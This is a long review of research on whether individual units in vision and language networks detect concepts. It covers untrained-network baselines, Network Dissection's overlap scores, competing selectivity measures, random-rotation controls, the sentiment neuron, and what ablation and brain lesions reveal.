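Le and colleagues' random-weight baseline has since become an important control. In 2019, Nasr and colleagues reported number-selective units in a network trained only to recognise objects. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) describes the experiment, which used 336 pictures of between 1 and 30 dots or shapes, in three sets that varied features such as dot size, total area and spacing. A unit counted as number-selective if its activation differed significantly between numbers but not between sets, with no significant interaction between the two. Of the 37,632 units, 3,601 (9.6%) met this criterion, and each responded most to one number and less to numbers further from it.

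Zhang and Wu then gave the same network random weights and found that 12.8% of its units were number-selective. Jang, Kim and colleagues also found such units after shuffling the weights of a trained AlexNet, as reported in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020). Kim and colleagues published the full study in 2021. Number-selective units can therefore appear without training on objects.

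Zhang and Wu went further and argued that the units were an illusion caused by too few test pictures. With 20 pictures instead of seven for each combination of number and set, only about 2% of the trained network's units qualified, and with 80, none did.

Chance differences between numbers cannot explain the original result, though. At the significance level used, they would produce at most about 376 such units, a tenth of the number found. The criterion also requires that a unit show no significant effect of the picture set, and with enough pictures, even a tiny effect becomes significant. Zhang and Wu's result therefore shows that the dots' appearance had some effect on the units, but the units could still have responded to number. Units can be fully unaffected by appearance, at least for familiar kinds of picture. In a network that Zhang and Wu trained to name the number of dots, about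 60% of units still qualified with 100 pictures per combination.

Nasr's group later confirmed in *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* that untrained networks contain number-selective units. But those units' preferred numbers clustered at the extremes of the range, and their responses varied more than those of units in the trained network. A unit that prefers the highest number shown may simply respond more as dots are added.

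Faces give a similar result. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and looked for units that responded significantly more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. On average, they found about 250 among the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer, compared with at most about 22 expected by chance. The stronger response to faces also held for new faces that had not been used to select the units.

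Baek and colleagues found units selective for only 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, mostly categories whose images the random network already grouped together. They suggest that a category is more likely to have such units if its images share a simple, distinctive layout. They also caution that selectivity from random wiring may differ from that seen in adult animals.

These results mean that researchers have to run the same test on an untrained copy of a network before concluding that training produced a selective unit. Training may still add something, because a unit can have a statistically reliable preference for faces and still be poor at telling them apart from other things. In Le and colleagues' network, training raised the best face neuron's accuracy from 67.0% to 81.7%. Baek and colleagues found that training on pictures that included a labelled face category reduced the number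 of face-selective units but made them more selective and improved face detection.

Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, found the same pattern for numbers. In AlexNet, 7.7% of units were number-selective before training on natural images and 5.7% afterwards, but those that remained selective were more sharply tuned. A simple classifier using the layer's activations identified which of two pictures had more dots with 84.5% accuracy before training and 85.4% after.

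The difference appeared in a harder task. The classifier had to pick the picture with the higher proportion of white dots when the other picture had more white dots in total. Its accuracy was 49.9% before training, no better than guessing, and 60.6% afterwards. Cho and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in the pattern across many units. In all 12 networks they tested, training made the patterns for number and proportion more distinct, which counting selective units would not have revealed.

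## Object detectors in image classifiers

Le and colleagues chose faces, bodies and cats in advance, then looked for the neuron that best matched each. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) started with the units and asked people what each one responded to. They compared two networks with AlexNet's design, one trained to sort pictures into 1,000 kinds of object and the other into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The scene network had received no labels for objects, so if one of its units detected beds, it was probably because beds help to tell scenes apart.

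For each unit, Zhou and colleagues took the 60 pictures that activated it most and showed online workers the parts that it responded to most strongly. The workers named a common theme and marked the pictures that did not fit it. A unit's precision was the share of pictures that did fit, and the researchers counted a theme only if precision was above 75%. About 60% of the units in each layer met that standard. In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 units appeared to detect objects, including 15 that responded to buildings and six that responded to lamps. The number of units per object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how common it was (0.54).

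The workers saw only the pictures that activated each unit most strongly, and they chose its theme after seeing them. A unit can pass this test and still miss nearly every example of its supposed concept, as AlexNet's monarch butterfly unit does.

### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers' judgements with labelled pictures to score every unit in the same way. Its collection, Broden, has more than 60,000 photographs and 1,197 labelled concepts, including 584 kinds of object, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, so they show where in a picture an object such as a bus is.

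A unit here is a channel, which produces an activation for each position in a picture. Bau and colleagues set a separate threshold for each unit, at the level that its activation exceeds in only 0.5% of all positions in all pictures. They enlarge the unit's map of activations to the size of the picture and mark the region above the threshold. They then compare this region with the pixels that carry a given label:

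IoU = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one of them

IoU stands for "intersection over union", where the intersection and the union are both totals over the whole collection. Scores range from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). Each unit gets the label for which it scores highest, and it counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, report these counts of object detectors in the last convolutional layer of two networks:

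| Network | Trained to recognise | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Objects | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Scenes | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet-152 | Objects | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet-152 | Scenes | 774 | 84 |

The layer has 256 units in AlexNet and 2,048 in ResNet-152, and between 19% and 42% of units count as object detectors. Most of these detect the same object as another unit. When trained on objects, ResNet-152 has about eleven units per object, and its most common detectors are for dogs.

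Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of the labels that other people had written for the same units. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the labels, compared with 82% of those written by people. Like Zhou and colleagues' workers, the raters saw only what activated each unit most.

### What an overlap of 4% looks like

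Suppose a collection of images has a million pixels, 8,000 of which show buses. A unit's marked region covers 5,000 pixels, or 0.5% of the total, and 520 of these fall on buses. The two regions together cover 5,000 + 8,000 − 520 = 12,480 pixels, so the score is 520 / 12,480, or about 0.042. The unit counts as a bus detector, although about 90% of its marked region shows something else and it misses 93.5% of the bus pixels.

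The overlap is still far above chance, since a randomly placed region of the same size would contain about 40 bus pixels and score 0.003. A score just above the cut-off is therefore good evidence that a unit responds more strongly to buses than to other things, but poor evidence that it detects buses. Bau and colleagues found that the ranking of networks stayed the same under other cut-offs, so the choice of cut-off matters less for comparing networks than for deciding what to call a single unit.

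A good unit can also score poorly. Every unit marks 0.5% of all positions, however common its concept is. If cars covered 5% of the pixels, a unit that marked nothing but cars could score at most 0.10. The activation maps are also coarse, so an enlarged region spills over the outline of the object. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, singles out units for buses and aeroplanes as good detectors because they score above 0.25.

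### Several measures of one unit

Gale and colleagues suspected that researchers disagreed about object detectors partly because they measured selectivity differently. These measures can give very different results for the same unit. In a hypothetical example, a unit is tested on 10,000 pictures, 200 of which show buses.

| Pictures | Number | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Buses | 54 | 80 |
| Buses | 66 | 20 |
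| Buses | 80 | 0 |
| Trams | 6 | 90 |
| Other things | 594 | 20 |
| Other things | 9,200 | 0 |

The unit's average activation is 28.2 for buses and 1.27 for everything else. The next table gives its scores on the measures that Gale and colleagues compared.

| Measure | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision over the top 60 | What share of the 60 strongest pictures show buses? | 90% |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity (CCMAS) | How far apart are the two averages, divided by their sum? | 0.91 |
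| Localist selectivity | Does every bus activate the unit more than every other picture? | No |
| Recall at perfect precision | What share of buses outrank every other picture? | 0% |
| Hit rate and false-alarm rate, threshold 50 | What share of buses, and of other pictures, exceed 50? | 27% and 0.06% |
| Hit rate and false-alarm rate, threshold 10 | What share of buses, and of other pictures, exceed 10? | 60% and 6.1% |

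This unit counts as a bus detector under the 75% rule, but 40% of buses do not activate it at all. At the lower threshold, only 120 of its 720 responses (17%) are to buses.

CCMAS uses the same formula as the index for face cells in monkeys, where the threshold was only 0.33. The invented unit scores much higher mainly because its activation is zero for most other pictures, which keeps their average low. Gale and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a unit that responds to only one picture of a bus has a perfect CCMAS of 1. A unit whose activation is always high, but slightly higher for every bus than for anything else, can score as low as 0.06 despite separating buses perfectly.

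### Results for AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet

Gale and colleagues applied these measures to more than 5,000 units in AlexNet's last three hidden layers and found no localist units. Of the 2,239 units they analysed in the last of these layers, 1,487 had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit had a CCMAS of 0.81 for maypoles and almost the same for chainsaws, but the most common category among the pictures that activated it most strongly was orangutans, at 14%. The best recall at perfect precision in the whole network was 8%, for a unit for monarch butterflies. At least one picture of something else activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the monarch pictures did.

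Gale and colleagues also looked for the threshold at which a unit's hit rate most exceeded its false-alarm rate. The largest gap was 91 percentage points, for another monarch unit. That requires a hit rate of at least 91% and a false-alarm rate of at most 9%, which is fairly good detection. They nevertheless judge all of AlexNet's hidden units to be poor detectors, because for every unit at least 96% of the pictures above its best threshold showed something other than its category. That figure is high partly because each category is rare. Their evidence rules out units that respond only to one category, but it does not show that every unit has a low hit rate or a high false-alarm rate.

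People did not recognise objects in the optimised images for most of these units either. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers 100 such images for each unit and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. Volunteers answered yes 71% of the time for the output units, which are trained to respond to named categories, but about 21% of the time for units in two hidden layers.

The researchers then tested units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. They used 100,000 ImageNet pictures, of which 300 showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses, and counted how many of the 100 pictures that activated each unit most were of buses.

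| Network and training | Units labelled "bus" | Range of IoU | Most buses in any unit's top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 7 | 0.04–0.15 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 17 | 0.04–0.17 | 41 |
| GoogLeNet, objects | 25 | 0.04–0.11 | 58 |

No unit reached 75%. In the GoogLeNet trained on objects, the unit with the highest overlap score had no buses in its top 100. The best unit's 58 buses were only 19% of the 300. A lower threshold includes more buses but also more pictures of other things. Nearly all the buses produced some activation in these units, but so did between 22% and 97% of the other pictures, depending on the unit.

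The units are bus detectors at least in the weakest sense, which is that they respond more strongly to buses than to other things. Buses were only 0.3% of the pictures but 58 of the top 100, nearly 200 times what chance would produce.

### Parts, textures and subtypes

A unit that detects buses badly may detect something else well. If it responded to long rows of windows, trams and trains would count as false alarms, and a bus seen from the front would count as a miss. The six lamp units that Zhou and colleagues found in their scene network each responded to a particular type of lamp. If the types were equally common and each unit detected its own type perfectly, each would have a hit rate of 17% for "lamp". A category can also be too narrow for a unit. One GoogLeNet unit in the Network Dissection studies responded to both horses and dogs, so it would have many false alarms as a detector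 of either animal.

Gale and colleagues accept part of this reply. They think the monarch unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in monarchs than in other categories. But this is a different claim from saying that the unit detects monarchs, and someone who looks at the pictures that activate a unit most strongly can usually find a label that fits them. To test the reply, a researcher would have to write down the narrower label, have people apply it to new pictures without seeing the activations, and measure hits and false alarms again.

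The measure used in such a test needs to penalise labels that are too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to dogs and cats but not to a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. It responds only to animals, so its precision is perfect for "animal" as well as for "pet". It responds to every dog, so its hit rate is perfect for "dog" as well as for "pet", but only "pet" has a perfect IoU.

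They turned this idea into two checks on the measures, one of which randomly deletes half of a concept's labels to see whether the score falls. Only five of the 18 measures passed both: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score (which combines hit rate and precision) and the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision over the pictures that activate a unit most strongly failed, as did the difference between average activations, which is the top half of the CCMAS formula. Network Dissection uses IoU, so its measure is sound by this standard, but a score of 0.04 is too low to justify the word "detector".

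Some units with low overlap scores classify new pictures well. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found an aeroplane unit in a version of VGG-16 trained on scenes. Its overlap score (IoU) was only 0.09, but a single threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from the others with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of aeroplane pictures above the threshold and the share of other pictures below it.

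This result is compatible with Gale and colleagues' figures, though it looks very different, because aeroplanes are rare. If the unit responds to 85.6% of pictures with aeroplanes and 14.4% of pictures without them, and 0.2% of all the pictures show aeroplanes, only about 1% of its responses are to aeroplanes.

### Single units and random directions

Finding a concept in a single unit would mean little if concepts were just as easy to find in arbitrary mixtures of units. A layer with 256 units gives each picture 256 activations, which are the coordinates of a point in a 256-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A random direction in this space corresponds to a weighted sum of all the units, with weights chosen at random.

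*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared single units with random directions in AlexNet and in a network trained on handwritten digits. For each unit or direction, the researchers collected the pictures with the highest values. The sets looked coherent in both cases. In the digit network, random directions picked out features such as a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that "the space, rather than the individual units," contains the information about meaning.

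Bau and colleagues tested this conclusion with Network Dissection. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and applied a random rotation, which replaced them with 256 perpendicular mixtures of those units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. With partial rotations, the drop was smaller and grew with the angle.

A rotation does not destroy information. If f is the list of original activations, the rotated list is Qf, and the reverse rotation Qᵀ recovers it exactly:

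Qᵀ(Qf) = f

Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet's later layers on original and rotated activations, and the network reached 51.9% accuracy with the originals and 51.7% with the rotated ones. In their longer account, they repeated the full rotation ten times on networks trained on objects and on scenes, and the number of concepts matched to single units fell in both kinds of network. Concepts therefore line up with single units much more often than they would with arbitrary axes, even though a network can classify pictures about equally well without this alignment.

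### Why the two experiments disagree

Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the pictures that produced the strongest activations. They judged these by eye, without scoring them or using raters who were unaware of which pictures came from single units. Bau and colleagues scored regions across the whole collection of pictures against a fixed list of concepts.

Suppose one unit activates at 10 for dogs, another activates at 10 for grass, and both are zero otherwise. A direction that mixes them equally has the value (dog + grass) / √2.

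| Picture | Dog unit | Grass unit | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on a lawn | 10 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Dog indoors | 10 | 0 | 7.1 |
| Empty lawn | 0 | 10 | 7.1 |

Further down the ranking, the mixture responds equally to dogs indoors and to lawns without dogs. A viewer who saw only the pictures that activate it most strongly might call it a dog direction, because they all show dogs on lawns. Similarly, in Zhou, Bau and colleagues' study, the pictures that most strongly activated a random mixture consistently showed heads, but across the whole collection the mixture overlapped less with heads than the best single unit did.

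The experiments also support different conclusions that are compatible, since random directions can often look meaningful while single units look meaningful more often. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reported this pattern from experience with optimised images. Bau and colleagues' list of concepts may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because a mixture such as "dog on a lawn" gets no credit if the list has no name for it. But single units can also respond to things without names, so this limitation affects them as well as random directions.

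### How to build the baseline

A fair random-direction baseline treats random mixtures of units the same way as single units. The researcher takes the mixtures from the same layer, tests them on the same pictures, and sets a new threshold for each mixture by the same rule. If each unit received the best of 1,197 labels, each mixture must too. The comparison should also use equal numbers, such as 256 units and 256 mixtures, because the best of many candidates usually beats the best of a few.

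The same applies to a claim about one unit. Someone who searched 256 units for the best bus detector should compare it with the best of the 256 mixtures produced by a random rotation, rather than with an average mixture, and repeat this for many rotations. If the unit beats the best mixture in 99 of 100 rotations, the alignment is unlikely to be luck. If people judge the pictures, they should not know which set came from a real unit. Higgins and colleagues used this kind of baseline for monkey face cells. The baseline does not replace the comparison with an untrained copy of the network.

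A unit can detect its concept better than random directions do without being the best direction for it. For example, a direction chosen to separate buses from other things may detect buses better than any single unit. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) makes the broader objection that studying neurons one at a time ignores information spread across many of them and takes an impractical amount of human attention.

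### Axes that networks share

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, found that axes were consistent between networks with different designs and training goals, between individual brains, and between brains and networks that process the same kind of input. If a layer's axes were arbitrary, we would not expect separately trained networks to have similar ones. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) suggests that the axes are similar because sufficiently hard tasks force networks towards the same ones, down to single units.

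These findings support Bau and colleagues against Szegedy and colleagues, but they concern whether axes agree between networks, not whether each unit detects a single concept. Two networks can share a unit that responds to several things. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) examines whether a unit carries more information about something than a random direction does, regardless of whether it encodes a single concept. It describes vision network units as much closer to the best possible alignment than the language model coordinates it studies.

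*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes single neurons in vision models less favourably, as frequently polysemantic and lacking any special alignment with meaning. Frequent polysemanticity is compatible with the rotation experiment, since fewer than half of the units in Zhou, Bau and Torralba's counts were object detectors even at the lenient cut-off. A lack of special alignment is hard to reconcile with the 80% fall in the number of concepts in that experiment.

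Recent claims about individual axes still rest partly on selected examples. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports that several similar neurons in an autoencoder for small colour pictures respond to woodland scenes, and calls them "grandmother neurons". It also says the evidence is insufficient to conclude that the whole network uses a local code. Several neurons detecting the same kind of scene would count against the idea that each concept has only one neuron.

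*Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) looks for meaningful mixtures in models that process both pictures and text. It uses independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. Some of the resulting directions have their highest values on one kind of object, and others on one part of the picture, such as a corner. Each direction has two ends, and the researchers displayed whichever was easier to interpret. This is reasonable for illustrations, but choosing between two ends makes it easier to find a coherent set of pictures, so a fair comparison would give random directions the same choice.

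## The sentiment neuron and what deleting units shows

Overlap scores and random-direction baselines measure how well a unit's activation matches a concept, but not whether the network uses the unit. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) of OpenAI reported some evidence that one unit matched a concept and that the network used it. They trained a network to predict the next character in more than 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels showing which reviews were favourable.

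The network was an LSTM with 4,096 units. It read text one character at a time and passed a list of numbers, its state, from each step to the next. The researchers took every unit's value after the last character of a text and trained a simple classifier to predict from these values whether the text was positive or negative. They used the classifier's weights to identify one unit. Its final values for IMDB film reviews fell into two clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones.

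A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30% of the IMDB test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred that the unit contained almost all the information the network retained about sentiment. They then fixed the unit's value while the network generated new reviews, which were positive at 1 and mostly negative at −1.

This second result rests on a few printed samples that nobody scored. Three of the five negative samples open with praise, such as "Great little item". The researchers suggest that the training data may explain this, since it had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The negative samples are better evidence than the positive ones, because a network trained on this data would probably write mostly positive reviews without any interference. The researchers did not report the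 effect of holding other units at extreme values, which would have shown whether the effect is specific to this unit.

### Classifying reviews without the sentiment neuron

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested whether one unit held nearly all the network's information about sentiment. They trained new classifiers on the network's final values, using all the units, all except the sentiment neuron, or the sentiment neuron alone.

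| Units used | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points and raised it slightly on one dataset. Differences this small could be due to chance, since the researchers split each dataset only once. They also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron alone. A hundred units have an obvious advantage over one, but the result shows that the network holds plenty of information about sentiment outside that neuron.

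These findings are compatible with the original 92.30% accuracy. If many units carry the same information, one of them can be almost as accurate as all of them together, and leaving it out can barely reduce accuracy. The small gap between one unit and all units shows how little the others add, but not how much they duplicate. Donnelly and Roegiest found a similar unit when they retrained the network, so the original was not an accident of one training run, though the new unit responded to positive and negative text the opposite way round.

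They also questioned what the network's final values represent. When they added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test text from the Stanford dataset, the accuracy of the classifier that used all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word made little difference, but adding ten lowered accuracy to about 50%. The final values therefore depend heavily on the most recent words. Radford and colleagues describe the sentiment neuron as a running estimate of local sentiment, which is a narrower label than "the sentiment of the review".

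Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit only from the classifier's inputs. The unit still worked normally while the network processed the text, so it could influence the other units at every step. Their result shows that a classifier can do without the unit, but it doesn't show that the network can. The next table separates the three claims.

| Claim | Test | Result for the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
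| The unit carries the information | Predict sentiment from the unit alone | It does, and so do other units |
| Setting the unit changes behaviour | Hold it at an extreme value while the network writes | Probably, judging by a few unscored samples |
| The network needs the unit | Hold it at a neutral value while the network predicts real reviews | Neither team tested this |

For the third test, a researcher would compare the extra errors in opinionated and neutral passages, then do the same for other units. Later language models also represent sentiment, though not necessarily in one neuron. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models, and that intervening on this direction changes the models' behaviour.

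### Selective units and average accuracy

Researchers have deleted units in image classifiers and measured the effect on thousands of pictures. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested whether the most selective units are also the most important. They used a network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10's ten categories of small photographs, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They measured how selective each unit was for its best category, using the same kind of index as for face cells. Then they fixed the unit's activation at zero and measured how much worse the network performed.

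A unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of how much damage deleting it caused. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 would mean that more selective units always caused more damage and 0 means no relationship. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so deleting more selective units tended to cause less damage. This negative relationship came mostly from the early layers and was absent in the later ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be a misleading way to understand a network, and that such units might even harm it.

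*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured how deleting a unit changed accuracy on each category separately. One unit in an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responded to beds. Deleting it reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Deleting a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deleting the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

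With equal numbers of test pictures per category, the overall drop is the average of the drops for all the categories:

overall drop = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₃₆₅) / 365

The 23-point drop in accuracy on youth hostels therefore lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. A made-up network with 100 categories shows why selective units can even seem less important than others.

| Deleted unit | Effect on the categories | Largest drop | Overall drop |
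|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | One loses 40 points, the rest lose nothing | 40 | 0.4 |
| Unselective | Each loses 1 point | 1 | 1.0 |

Zhou and colleagues found that deleting AlexNet's more selective units reduced overall accuracy less than deleting its less selective ones, as in Morcos and colleagues' results. But it reduced accuracy more for the category most affected by the deletion. The two groups interpret the smaller overall effect differently.

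The largest of 365 drops will be large partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues compared it with a baseline. They rotated the layer's activations at random, deleted one of the resulting mixtures of units and rotated the rest back. Deleting a single unit reduced accuracy in the worst-affected category more than deleting a random mixture did. They also deleted units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy for a given category. Five such deletions lowered accuracy for that category by about 28 points on average, while deleting random units made a negligible difference.

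The damage also depends on how the network was trained. Zhou and colleagues trained a version with dropout, switching off a random half of the layer's units at each training step. Deleting a single unit then did much less damage to any category, and fewer units matched a nameable concept. Dropout had forced the network to spread its information across units, and it lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

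### Training networks to be less selective

Deleting a unit shows what a finished network relies on, but not whether it had to develop selective units in the first place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

The added term discourages selectivity when α is negative and encourages it when α is positive. Twenty networks were trained at each setting. Without the term, an 18-layer network for a reduced version of ImageNet had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the term. Encouraging selectivity reduced accuracy even at the weakest setting, and at α = 5 accuracy was about 25%.

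The networks could have passed this test by moving selectivity from single units into mixtures of units, so Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective mixture in each layer. The selectivity of these mixtures also fell, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

This is good evidence that an image classifier can do without units selective for its output categories, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the selective units it has. Selectivity for a category is also different from selectivity for a concept. A perfect bed detector would respond to bedrooms, youth hostels and hotel rooms, so its score on this index could be modest. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that deleting selective units from the early and intermediate parts of the network it studied did more damage early in training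 than later, while those in the last part stayed important throughout.

### When deletion hides a unit's role

Deleting a unit can have little effect because other units perform the same function. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that make words beginning with a vowel more likely after "an". The researchers measured changes in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities stay the same. Removing all six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually gave a divergence near zero.

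They then switched off nearly everything else in the six layers concerned and tested every combination of the six neurons. With all six active, the average divergence from the normal prediction was 0.06. Removing any one left it below 0.07, and removing all six raised it to 4.56. With only the strongest neuron active, the divergence was 0.68, yet the other five did almost as well as all six. The sentiment neuron is likewise nearly sufficient for a classifier but unnecessary. Not every group is this redundant. In one that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

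Researchers can check for backup units by deleting groups as well as single units, and comparing the effect of deleting each group with that of deleting the same number of random units from the same layers. Larger parts of a model can also serve as backups. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers delete one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensates.

A unit that seems to compensate for a deleted one may have been counteracting it all along. Suppose unit A adds 10 points to the score of an answer, and unit B always subtracts 0.4 points for each point that A adds. Together they contribute 6. Deleting A also ends B's subtraction, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10, which looks like compensation by B. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, call a unit like B a counterweight. They studied four language models that judged statements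 true or false, and changed the activation of the one or two most important neurons in steps. Of 81 later units or directions, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the change, 52 of them as counterweights. A backup that switched on only after a loss would not respond in a straight line, so researchers can distinguish it from a counterweight by changing a unit's value in steps, but not by a single deletion.

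The effect of deleting one unit may also be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by their importance for reasoning on each half of the data. The two rankings correlated at only 0.059 for single neurons, but at 0.781 for groups of 100. A researcher who reports damage from deleting one unit should therefore show that the damage recurs with new inputs.

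### When deletion exaggerates a unit's role

Deleting a unit usually means setting its output to zero, which may be a value the rest of the network never normally receives. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives an example from a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead over the alternative by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had for other capital questions, the lead barely changed. Their activations were typically about 2.5 in size and varied by only about 0.12 between questions. A comparison with random neurons would not have shown that the model depended on a nearly constant signal with no apparent information about any particular capital.

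The remedy is to replace a unit's activation with its average or with its value for another input. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this removes the information that varies between inputs and keeps what is constant. For a supposed cat unit, the replacement values should come from pictures without cats, because an average over cat pictures would keep the cat signal.

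Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average did more damage to their CIFAR-10 networks than fixing them at zero, probably because these units output exactly zero for many pictures, which makes zero a normal value for them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural range, which can be harmless or can activate parts of the network that are normally dormant. Holding the sentiment neuron at 1 throughout a review carries the same risk, since its value normally changes as the text goes on.

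Even a realistic replacement can cause damage unrelated to the concept. If deleting a "cat" unit makes a network worse at recognising everything, its errors on cats are not evidence of a cat detector. The damage has to be compared with the effect on the network's other abilities. The bed unit does well on this comparison, because deleting it harmed recognition of scenes with beds far more than recognition of the average scene.

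In a second experiment, Yavuz used riddles that need two steps. The answer to one was Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and finding it required first identifying Simba. Yavuz set 12 neurons to the values they had when the model was asked only who the main character is, and the answer changed to Simba. The same method changed the preferred answer in 10 of 11 riddles in one model, while changing random neurons never did. But inserting values from an unrelated riddle also typically reduced the correct answer's lead by 85%, so part of the effect was general disruption.

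### Lesions and stimulation in brains

Researchers cannot switch off one chosen concept cell in a patient and see whom the patient still recognises. Thomas and French (2016), in *Grandmother cells*, accept that very selective cells exist but doubt that recognition depends on them. They cite recordings of 219 cells in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys that had learned to tell pictures of trees from other pictures. A program that used the cells' activity to identify which kind of picture a monkey had seen was right 83% of the time. Leaving out the 57 cells that responded to only one kind did not significantly change the program's accuracy, but leaving out 49 cells that were more broadly tuned made it much less accurate.

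The selective cells probably contributed little because each responded to only a few of the pictures in its category. In the terms used for artificial units, they had few false alarms but a low hit rate. The experiment shares a limitation with Donnelly and Roegiest's. The researchers removed the cells from a program's inputs, not from the monkey's brain, so the result shows where the information is but not what the monkey used.

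Brain damage removes cells, but far too many at once to test what a single one does. Thomas and French cite a review of 79 patients who had lost knowledge of broad categories, such as animals or fruit and vegetables, but never of only a single familiar thing. They argue that if recognition depended on grandmother cells, some patient should have lost the ability to recognise just one person. They add that similar cells tend to lie close together, so in that case early Alzheimer's disease should sometimes destroy all the cells for one person and few others.

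This argument is weak for the concept cells in the medial temporal lobe. Rey, Ison and colleagues recorded one cell that responded to Vladimir Putin and another that responded to the Taj Mahal on the same wire, so neighbouring cells there can have unrelated preferences. If hundreds of thousands of cells respond to one person and are scattered among others, no natural injury would destroy only those cells. The absence of patients who have lost a single concept is therefore evidence against small clusters of indispensable cells, but not against scattered ones.

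Lesions are more informative about whole regions. H.M. could still recognise people he already knew after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus on both sides, so such recognition can survive heavy damage there. But part of the hippocampus remained, so his case does not show that recognition can happen without the hippocampal cells that respond to familiar people. His memory loss is evidence that people need the region to form lasting new memories, but it does not show that the loss of concept cells was the cause.

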